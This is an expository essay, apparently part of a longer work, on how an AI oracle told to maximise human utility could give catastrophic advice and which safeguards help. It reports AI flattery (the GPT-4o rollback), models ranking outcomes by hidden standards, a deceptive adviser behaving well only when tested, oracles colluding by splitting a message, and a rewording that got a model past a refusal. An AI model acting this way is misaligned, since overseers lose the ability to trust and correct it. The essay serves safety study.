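People have often exposed harmful policies that looked successful by official measures. During the Emergency in India, from 1975 to 1977, the government set sterilisation targets to slow population growth. Doctors sterilised more than six million people in a single year, so the campaign looked successful by the number of operations, but officials had pressured or forced many people into having them.

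The government had censored the press and jailed many of its opponents, so there was little public criticism. But voters removed it from power in the 1977 election, and the new government abandoned compulsory sterilisation. The election ended the policy because voters still judged the sterilisation campaign by their own standards and could vote in secret, but it came too late for most people who had already had the operation.

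In Britain, journalists and judges eventually corrected a misplaced trust in accounting software. From 1999, the Post Office used a system called Horizon, which showed money missing from many local branches. Courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran those branches, although many insisted that the software was wrong. Some were told that nobody else had reported a problem. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009, and the victims began to organise. In 2019, the High Court examined technical records of the software's faults and ruled that the faults could have caused the apparent losses.

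In both countries, the people who suffered knew something was wrong and could appeal to an institution with the power to act on their complaints. China had no such institution during the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain on the basis of those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued it.

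An oracle's plan could escape correction even in a country with elections and a free press. Judges, journalists and opposition politicians might all consult the same oracle, or the plan might leave its victims too contented to complain. It might also spread the harm so thinly that nobody had as strong a reason to organise as the people who ran post offices did.

The dissidents in prase's longer version of the story notice the error, but the majority defeats them. The catastrophe can therefore happen even when some people see the error, if they can't convince or stop the others.

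## Would a system that understands people avoid the error?

People would not need to notice an error in the oracle's definition of utility if the definition had none. When prase wrote the story in 2011, it was natural to imagine programmers typing in a slightly wrong formula for human utility. Present systems instead learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Anyone who asks one whether people want compulsory, constant bliss will hear that hardly anybody does. An oracle built on such a system would presumably not recommend turning humanity into happiness automata.

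The objection that an oracle that understands people would avoid the error is strong against crude errors but weaker against subtler ones, because an oracle can know what people value and still rank plans by something else.

### Karnofsky's short program

In emails with Tallinn after their 2011 conversation, Karnofsky wrote a short program for the kind of oracle he had in mind. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver ask for a different one.

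Karnofsky described the step that builds the utility function as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". He thought that only the prediction step had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time, and he asked Tallinn which step worried him. Tallinn named the prediction step, although ten days earlier he had warned that a user might accidentally destroy the world by asking an ambiguous question. In prase's story, the predictions are fine, and the harm comes from building the utility function, which Karnofsky treated as routine.

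Karnofsky (2012) made the argument publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which discusses the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that a tool of this kind might misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for it to trick anyone about its results.

In the same post, Karnofsky considered a powerful AI that acts on its own to maximise a utility function its builders believe is safe. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the builders' argument, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He did not trust anyone to define utility correctly in advance, but he trusted the tool because its users would look at the plan, see that it had misunderstood them and change the request.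 The people in prase's story no longer check the oracle's plans this way.

Yudkowsky replied that the program had four "magical" parts, meaning parts whose workings nobody had explained, and that one of them was understanding what the user wants. He argued that an instruction such as "show the user the consequences" sounds simple in English but goes wrong in unexpected ways once programmers turn it into something a machine can optimise. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

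Yudkowsky did not think the task was impossible. In the same reply, he said that what people want is complicated, but not infinitely so, and that it can be learned.

### Barnett and MIRI

Language models have since become good at working out what people mean. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect aligning AI with human values to be easier than they once thought. By his account, they had thought it was hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can, and also hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function.

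Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had made great progress on the first task. A person could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good and usually get a sensible answer. He expected people would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

He contrasted this with MIRI's older illustrations. In one by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a wish-granting machine throws her out. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Language models seldom take requests so literally.

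Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. The complexity of those values made this harder, he said, because there was more to transfer correctly. He compared progress in understanding people to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which help with the easy part of an unsolved problem.

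Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had answered a claim he never made. He meant that people can now consult a model's judgement openly, which is different from the model privately understanding them. Another commenter summarised his position as a very short program that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Someone else replied that a stranger would be slower and less intelligent than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI itself.

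Barnett's argument is more persuasive for an oracle than for an AI that acts on its own, because an honest oracle only has to rank plans by a good standard and doesn't have to care about people. Its builders could use a language model's judgement as that standard.

The advice would then be only as good as that judgement. Barnett counts a value function as adequate if it is about as good as human judgement, and thinks it unreasonable to demand more. That standard is fair for most requests, since any ordinary person knows not to throw someone's mother out of a building. But few people would let an ordinary person choose humanity's future from a million plans. Ordinary people also disagree on many of the questions such a choice involves, so human-level judgement does not give a single answer.

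### Knowing what people value and acting on it

To avoid the error, an oracle must know what people value, use that knowledge as the standard for its advice, and keep to that standard while it searches a very large number of plans for the best one.

There is good evidence that models know what people value, at least in familiar cases. In the modified Moral Turing Test mentioned earlier, 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's more highly in almost every respect. This shows that GPT-4's evaluations seemed right to people, though they could still have been wrong. The test also did not include plans for reorganising society.

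Using this knowledge is a separate ability from having it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model still had the knowledge that people want honest advice, but its training had rewarded something else. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

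The charity experiment by Maier and colleagues may show a milder case of the same gap, since ChatGPT advised users to donate much less than it donated when it decided alone. But adjusting to users may be the better behaviour, because the money was theirs.

There is least evidence about whether a model would keep to a good standard during a long search. The forum user VojtaKovarik, who broadly sided with MIRI, wrote under Barnett's post that current models do care about people's preferences. On this view, the difficulty is making powerful AI care robustly, so that its concern survives heavy optimisation and does not turn into a pursuit of approval. VojtaKovarik would be more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could "jailbreak", even without extra filters on inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to break its own rules. People often find one through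 a kind of search, trying many wordings until one works.

An oracle could make a similar discovery without anyone intending it. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 1,000. If it compares ten plans, it has a 99% chance of judging them all correctly. If it searches a million plans, it misjudges about 1,000. Suppose one in ten of those mistakes makes a bad plan look excellent, and only ten of the million plans really are excellent. About 110 plans then look excellent to the model, and the one it picks has a 9% chance of being good.

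Stephen McAleese pointed out in the same comments that developers typically make a reward model by adding a scoring component to a trained language model, so it starts with everything the language model knows. He took this as a reason to doubt that a model's knowledge and its preferences are separate. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the scores of such models stopped tracking true quality under heavy optimisation. Knowledge of language and people did not prevent this failure, though a much more capable model's scores might keep tracking quality under more optimisation.

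### The values that models express

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models value from the choices they make. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model preferred, A or B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

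They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and some random variation with standard deviation *σ*(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that sees no difference between two outcomes chooses each half the time, and the larger the gap in utility, the more consistent its choice.

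The larger models were surprisingly coherent. A model that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* has circular preferences, which no utility function can describe. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in 25% of sets of three outcomes. The rate for the largest models was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

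Coherence doesn't make a model's values good, since a model that ranked outcomes alphabetically would also have no circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. An oracle's users should worry about this, because a model can say that all lives count equally, as most people would, and still rank outcomes by a different standard.

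The ten-to-one figure itself deserves some caution. The forced choice gave the model no way to say that two outcomes were equally good. The researchers also assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a given country follows the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln(*N*) + *b*,

which often fitted the choices very well. On this curve, if *a* is small, it takes a large change in numbers to make up for a small difference between countries. Suppose that doubling the number of lives adds only 0.1 to the utility, and that every *σ* is 1. A model that chose Japan just 59% of the time when the numbers were equal would then have an exchange rate of ten to one. So the ratio could reflect a strong preference between countries, or a slight one in a model that pays little attention to numbers.

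Neither would be a good basis for advice on a plan for humanity. On a logarithmic curve, saving ten million people instead of one million adds only as much utility as saving ten people instead of one. Anyone who thinks each life matters equally would call that a specification error, even though nobody wrote it into the model.

Critics can also question whether these choices reveal values at all. In 2023, before *Utility Engineering* appeared, the forum user Max H doubted that language models had anything like human motivation. Max H argued that whether a model answers a dangerous question or refuses depends mostly on the first word of its reply, so any motives would have to fit into the single step of computation that produces it. The argument is somewhat weaker now that many models reason at length before they answer. Mazeika and colleagues also have evidence that the utilities are more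 than a convenient summary. Larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, and the researchers could partly predict a model's utilities from its internal activity.

The dispute about motives matters less for an oracle than it seems. If a model ranks its plans by the same standard that guides its choices, that standard determines the advice, whether or not it counts as a value.

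Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, probably because their training data overlap. A second opinion from a rival company's oracle might therefore repeat the same mistake. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers say this does not show that models actively resist correction. But if people asked an oracle whether to revise its definition of utility, it would use that same definition to answer.

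These results describe older models, and the newer ones that have replaced them may express different values. The method would still be useful for checking them, because it can reveal a standard that nobody stated.

### Definitions that nobody wrote

Developers who never write a formula for human utility still give the oracle a definition of it, partly through the training target. If they reward answers that users rate highly, the working definition of a good answer is one that people like soon after reading it. That is close to what people want from a recipe. But the results of advice on whether to leave a marriage or reorganise a country may take years to appear, and a rating given after a minute cannot reflect them.

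Developers also publish statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents can define utility without using the word. For example, a rule that preventing serious harm comes before respecting people's choices would determine in advance how an oracle ranks many compulsory policies. At least outsiders can read the document and object to it, which they can't easily do with millions of thumbs-up ratings.

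Mazeika and colleagues took a more deliberate approach, retraining a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly based on profiles from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside its training. The approach also made the choice of standard visible, so anyone could ask why the assembly was American and whether simulated citizens would vote as real ones do.

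People are least likely to notice the part of the definition that comes from how the oracle interprets an ambiguous question. Suppose a city asks, "How can we reduce loneliness the most with this year's budget?" The city measures loneliness from 0 to 10 and counts anyone who scores 6 or more as lonely. It can afford one of two plans.

| Plan | Effect | Fall in number of lonely people | Total fall in scores |
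|---|---|---|---|
| Social clubs | 9,000 people go from 6 to 5 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Home visits | 3,000 people go from 10 to 6 | 0 | 12,000 |

If the question means "How can we have the fewest lonely people?", the answer is social clubs, and home visits achieve nothing. If it means "How can we remove the most loneliness?", the answer is home visits. Both readings are reasonable, but an oracle that replies "Open social clubs" has chosen one, and the mayor may never learn about the other.

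Knowing people well helps the oracle guess, but a good guess can still be wrong. If 60% of mayors who ask this question mean the first reading, an oracle that always adopts the likelier reading gives the other 40% the wrong advice. It could avoid this by asking which they meant or by answering both versions. (Some researchers would go further and design systems to stay uncertain about what people want.)

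The question "How do we maximise human utility?" leaves many choices open, including whether to count future people and which theory of wellbeing to use. Ten independent choices with two options each would give 1,024 readings. A system that understood people would know that they disagree about these choices, and could say so before recommending anything. But if users rate a confident plan higher than a list of questions, training on those ratings will teach the system to choose one reading and present a plan.

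## Which safeguards interrupt the sequence, and what do they cost?

Even an oracle that understands people well could work from a flawed definition of utility. But the catastrophe in prase's story happens only if all five conditions hold, so people could prevent it by reliably removing any one of them.

Nobody would want to remove the good record, because it makes the oracle useful. People can only stop the record from counting for too much. Since they alter the oracle before they ask about utility, they could treat it as a new machine, with a record that starts again from zero. In the earlier example of one-hour checks and 1,000-hour mistakes, that would cost them almost 1,000 hours of extra checking. The new record would still consist of factual answers, though, so it would not test the definition of utility. (Caps on reliance and regular resets also weaken the record's influence, but neither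 undoes what people have already done on the oracle's advice.)

### Random audits

Auditors can restore some of the lapsed checking without testing every answer. Suppose they test a random share *q* of *N* answers, each answer is wrong with probability *p*, and they recognise every wrong answer they test. The chance that they catch at least one error is

1 − (1 − *qp*)ᴺ.

If the oracle gives 1,000 answers with an error rate of 1%, about ten of them are wrong. Auditing 5% of the answers gives a 39% chance of catching at least one error. Auditing 30% raises the chance to 95% and, at an hour per audit, takes 300 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to audit every answer. Auditing 5% is enough if it continues for long enough, since the chance of catching at least one error rises to 99.3% over 10,000 answers.

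Audits also keep some people in practice at judging answers and provide ground-truth feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied more on a good adviser than on a bad one only when they got such feedback.

Auditors miss some errors. If they recognise only one error in ten, auditing 30% of the 1,000 answers has a 26% chance of catching at least one error, not 95%. Their managers can measure how many they miss by planting known errors among the answers, much as airports add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

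Audits fail for advice about goals because the auditors have no ground truth to check it against. If they use the oracle's own definition of utility, they will mark every recommendation correct and never catch the flaw in the definition, however many answers they audit. If they use their own moral judgement, the audit only shows how many of them agree with the advice.

Random selection also protects people poorly from a single enormous mistake. If auditors test a random 30% of answers regardless of the stakes, they have a 70% chance of skipping the plan for humanity. They would do better to test every answer above a certain level of importance and sample the rest.

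An AI adviser with a motive to mislead people could behave well whenever it recognised a test. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Chen and others to hide from the AI which tasks are tests. If the AI cannot remember its past tasks well and there are enough tests, a badly motivated AI either reveals its motive or behaves well to avoid detection. The oracle in prase's story has no bad motive, so it would give the same flawed advice in a test as in real use, and the testers would still need to recognise the flaw.

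### Limits on what people may ask

A simple safeguard is to forbid asking the oracle which plan would maximise utility. The oracle would forecast the results of any plan, but people would have to propose and rank the plans. Because the oracle would have no definition of utility, a flawed one could do no harm.

The ban prevents people from using the oracle to search for plans. Suppose the values of possible plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 plans that a government thinks of would be worth about 1.9 on average, while the best of a million plans searched by the oracle would be worth about 4.9. If the oracle's definition of utility were correct, the government would therefore lose about 3 points of value under the ban.

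People can also evade a ban by rewording the question. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said a coworker was targeting them and asked what tactics to expect, it listed some. Similarly, a government could ask the factual question "Which policy will most people call a success in 2050?" If it then adopts whatever policy the oracle names, it has made future approval its goal.

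Limits work even less well against the villain in prase's first story, who asks how to destroy the world. Mattsson and colleagues study games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and an AI must give both sides the same advice. They prove that, in a broad class of these games, advice that always lets a defender find the best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find theirs. The AI can avoid helping the attacker by saying nothing, but then it doesn't help the defender either.

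### Oracles that gain nothing by manipulating people

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two more elaborate restrictions for an oracle that is assumed to be extremely intelligent and to manipulate its users if this increased its reward.

The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as the price of wheat in three months.
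2. The oracle writes down a number, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random event with a small probability, say 1%, decides whether to hide the answer permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits three months, compares the number with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

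The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer that influences people. If *F* is the true price and *o* is the oracle's number, a suitable reward is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle maximises its average reward by giving the price it expects if its answer stays hidden.

Unfortunately, people don't use the answer in that world. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's errors fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

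This design does not suit the question "How do we maximise human utility?", because the automatic system would need a way to score the answer. If it used the flawed utility definition, it would reward the oracle for finding the plan that the definition overrates most. The plan would also have to take effect without anyone reading it, or there would be no results to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

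People can read every answer the low-bandwidth oracle gives, but it can choose only from a short list of answers they have already judged safe. After they act on its choice, they reward it according to the results. The oracle must aim only to maximise the reward for its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across many answers that each look harmless.

This design is more flexible because people can do the scoring. To choose a research project, for example, they can fund the oracle's pick and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, so people could ask which of five plans they will like best after a five-year trial without writing down a definition of utility.

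Their later judgement would then serve as the definition of utility, but it is also flawed, because a plan that made people easier to please would score well. A plan for all of humanity would leave no comparison group, so the method is better suited to a plan for a town. If none of the five plans is good, the oracle cannot suggest another.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having any goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Like the counterfactual oracle, it could make predictions about an imagined world in which it has no influence.

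*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind, because it would never reward the system for what happens after people read its predictions. To bring about a complicated disaster, the system would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that very few possible predictors do this and that training has no particular reason to favour them. The argument depends on assumptions about training that nobody has yet confirmed for a working system.

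Even if the safety argument is right, it does not remove the asker's error. If people ask which plan scores highest under a flawed definition of utility, a perfectly honest predictor will name that plan. The argument covers hidden goals that arise in the predictor. It does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and prase's story involves no hidden goals or deliberate misuse.

A Scientist AI would not supply the correct definition either. Its training data would separate facts from things people have said, so "Red is the best colour" would become a record that a particular person said it. The system could learn a lot about what people claim to value, but Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that it would arrive at moral truth.

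The system could help more by vetting plans. In a 2026 design, people name a harmful event, and the system withholds any answer whose release would raise the event's log-odds by more than a chosen threshold. For example, the event might have a 1% chance if the system gives no answer. An answer that raised this to 2% would increase the log-odds by about 0.7, and one that raised it to 3% would increase them by about 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the system would release only the first answer.

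Naming a few disasters is much easier than defining utility. In prase's longer story, the happiness automata die out, so a system that guarded against human extinction should withhold the plan. But if the automata had successors, the plan would pass unless the list of disasters also included the loss of freedom or of ordinary human life. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of which harmful event to guard against an "important and very difficult normative question" and leave it open. They say the event need not be perfectly specified, because the predictor's training does not use it as a goal. That is less reassuring if another AI searches a million plans for the highest-scoring one that passes, because the search will favour plans that do harm in ways nobody listed.

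The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This is reasonable for a plan to transform society, but in an epidemic, people could die if the AI refuses to recommend a treatment. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system, with independent verification and operational controls around it.

### Advisers that are unsure what people want

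Designers could build a system that treats human preferences as uncertain and asks about them, instead of trying to write a perfect definition of utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses an assistant that has learned about a person's preferences from their past choices. The assistant can carry out a new plan immediately, let the person decide, or do nothing.

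Suppose the assistant estimates that a plan is worth 1 point more than the status quo on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Carrying it out immediately gains 1 point on average. If the person knows their own preferences perfectly, letting them decide gains 1.40 points on average, because they will reject the plan whenever it would make them worse off. Asking them first is worthwhile if doing so loses less than 0.40 points.

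An assistant that is certain the plan is worth exactly 1 expects no such benefit from asking. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, asking only adds the risk that they will reject a plan the assistant is sure is good. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, with a fallible person, asking is never the best choice for an assistant that is certain of the person's preferences. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which assistants learned from 30 imperfect choices. An assistant that used only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never let the person decide, while those that allowed for uncertainty sometimes did.

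An oracle always leaves the decision to people, but the same reasoning applies to whether it should ask what they mean before it recommends a plan. The benefit of asking depends on how well they judge the plan. In the example, if people's errors in comparing the plan with the status quo have a standard deviation of about 3.5, asking gains 0.99 points, slightly less than the 1 point gained by going ahead without asking. People who approve everything without reading it gain 1 point either way. This safeguard therefore works best when people still check the plans.

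Uncertainty about the definition may not be a sufficient safeguard if the oracle averages over the possible definitions. In the earlier comparison of two definitions, compulsory pleasure implants scored 40 for felt happiness and −50 for informed preferences, while treating chronic pain scored 8 and 9. If a point means the same under both definitions, an oracle that gives the happiness definition a 90% chance of being right would score the implants at 31 on average and the pain treatment at 8.1. It would recommend the implants unless it gave the preference definition more than about a 35% chance.

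A more cautious oracle could judge each plan by its lowest score under any definition it considers plausible, and would then choose to treat chronic pain. But a single strange definition could rule out an excellent plan, so somebody has to decide which definitions are plausible. Neither rule helps if every definition on the list omits the same thing. In the model, the assistant always starts out treating the person's true preferences as possible, which makes its problem easier than a real oracle's.

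Asking people what they prefer takes time, and they may not have an answer. A person who cannot say whether a gain in health is worth a loss of freedom might, if forced to decide, choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that a system would wrongly treat this as irrationality. They recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable. An oracle that accepted such replies would have to present more than one plan, because people's preferences would not determine which was best.

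### Choosing among good plans instead of the best

Jessica Taylor's quantilisation method limits the damage from an error in the utility definition, even if nobody finds the error. Designers start with a source of ordinary plans, such as those experienced officials would draft. The oracle ranks these plans by its utility definition and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

A plan in that top group becomes 1/*q* times as likely to be chosen as before, and the other plans are never chosen. However flawed the definition is, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of a randomly drawn ordinary plan. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic and *q* is 1%, the chance of choosing a catastrophic plan is at most 1 in 10,000.

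Quantilisation would have helped in the earlier example of a language model with three possible answers. The good answer and the mediocre one, worth 0.9 and 0.6, each appeared 49% of the time. The bad answer, worth 0.4, appeared 2% of the time but got the highest score. Picking at random from the top 20% by score (*q* = 20%) gives the bad answer a 10% chance and the good answer a 90% chance. The average worth is then 0.85, compared with 0.4 for always picking the highest-scoring answer and 0.74 for picking at random from all the answers. With *q* at 2%, however, the method would always choose the bad answer.

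If the definition of utility is right, choosing a random plan from the top 1% means giving up the very best plans. When the worth of plans follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a plan chosen this way is worth about 2.7 on average, compared with about 4.9 for the best of a million.

The guarantee also depends on ordinary plans being fairly safe. That is plausible for a city's bus timetable, since officials have drafted many timetables and few have been disastrous. Nobody has similar experience with plans to maximise human utility, so nobody knows how many would be catastrophic. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 choices have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one.

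### Trials that people can reverse

If people cannot tell whether a plan is good, they can try it on a small scale and keep the option of stopping. The plan in the earlier example doubled its reach every year. Limiting it to 1% of the population until the harm appeared would have spared the other 99%.

A trial that judges the plan by the oracle's own definition of utility will miss whatever that definition ignores. People who have not seen the plan should therefore choose the measures in advance and include some that fall outside the definition. They might count how many participants leave when they are free to, or ask relatives whether the participants still seem like themselves. A randomly chosen comparison group would help show which changes the plan caused.

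Some plans are unsuitable even for a small trial. Participants with implants might never choose to leave, so the trial would be irreversible for them. Small trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. Giving a guaranteed income to the residents of one town, for example, will not show how the policy would affect prices and wages across the country.

Trials can also do great harm when the oracle is right. Suppose a health plan has a 90% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance of being disastrous. If the plan is good, a three-year trial on 1% of the country would lead to almost 150,000 avoidable deaths by delaying the benefits for everyone else. Even if the trial were certain to expose a bad plan, it would save lives on average only if adopting the bad plan nationwide without a trial would kill more than 1.35 million people. A death toll that high is implausible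 for most health plans but quite possible for a plan that reorganises all of society.

### Several independent advisers

A government could also refuse to act unless several oracles agree. If three oracles each have a 10% chance of endorsing a harmful plan and their errors are independent, the chance that all three endorse it is 0.1%. If they share the same flawed definition, that chance could be as high as 10%, because they may all make the same error. Using oracles from rival companies may not prevent this, because the oracles may still have very similar values.

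Advisers are more useful if they are deliberately given different definitions of utility. One could rank plans by happiness, another by informed preferences and a third by a list of goods. A plan that only one of them supports would need closer examination. But requiring them all to agree also blocks some good plans. If each of ten advisers has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a good plan, only about 35% of good plans will pass.

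Splitting one question between oracles can also create a danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten binary digits to answer. The users think only messages of up to five digits are safe, so they ask two oracles for half the answer each. If the users can't check either half separately, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. prase's oracle has no reason to do this, but a safeguard that relies on several advisers has to work for less honest ones too.

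### The cost of ignoring good advice

All these safeguards lead people to reject, delay or weaken some good advice. Fudenberg and Liang study how much influence to give an adviser that might be completely sound or completely hostile. In their main example, a hospital gains one point for treating a patient who needs it, loses one for treating a patient who doesn't, and scores zero for leaving a patient untreated.

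If 300 of 1,000 patients need the treatment, the hospital can gain 300 points by following a sound adviser and lose 300 by following a hostile one. Without an adviser it would treat nobody and score zero, so ignoring a sound adviser leaves 300 people without a treatment they need. The hospital can also limit an adviser's influence by restricting its information about the patients. If the information singles out only 100 patients, the adviser can change the treatment of at most those 100, so the hospital can gain or lose at most 100 points. Restricting the information therefore reduces the possible gain from a sound adviser as much as it reduces the possible loss from a hostile one.

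The trade-off is worse when the need for treatment is closer to 50%. If 400 of the 1,000 patients need the treatment, a hostile adviser can claim that they all belong to a group of 600, when nobody in that group needs it. The claim matches the hospital's records, which show only how many patients need treatment overall. Since two-thirds of the group would seem to need it, the hospital treats all 600 and loses 600 points. The table gives the results for different levels of influence.

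| Adviser's influence | If sound | If hostile | Best when the chance of a hostile adviser is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +400 | −600 | below 1/3 |
| Limited | +200 | −200 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The oracle in prase's story differs from both of these advisers because its definition agrees with people's values on most ordinary questions, so people would lose more by ignoring it on those questions than the model implies. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly sound advisers to future work. The model also assumes that the harm from wrongly treating a patient exactly equals the benefit from correctly treating one, which poorly describes a plan that could ruin everything people value.

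If people can only accept or reject a plan, and the loss from a bad plan would be *K* times the gain from a good one, they should accept it when the chance that it is bad is below 1/(1 + *K*). That limit is 50% when the loss equals the gain and about 1% when the loss is 100 times the gain. In the earlier example, even a careful team had a 20% chance of getting the utility definition badly wrong. At that risk, people should reject the plan if the possible loss is more than four times the possible gain, although 80% of the time they would be rejecting a good plan.
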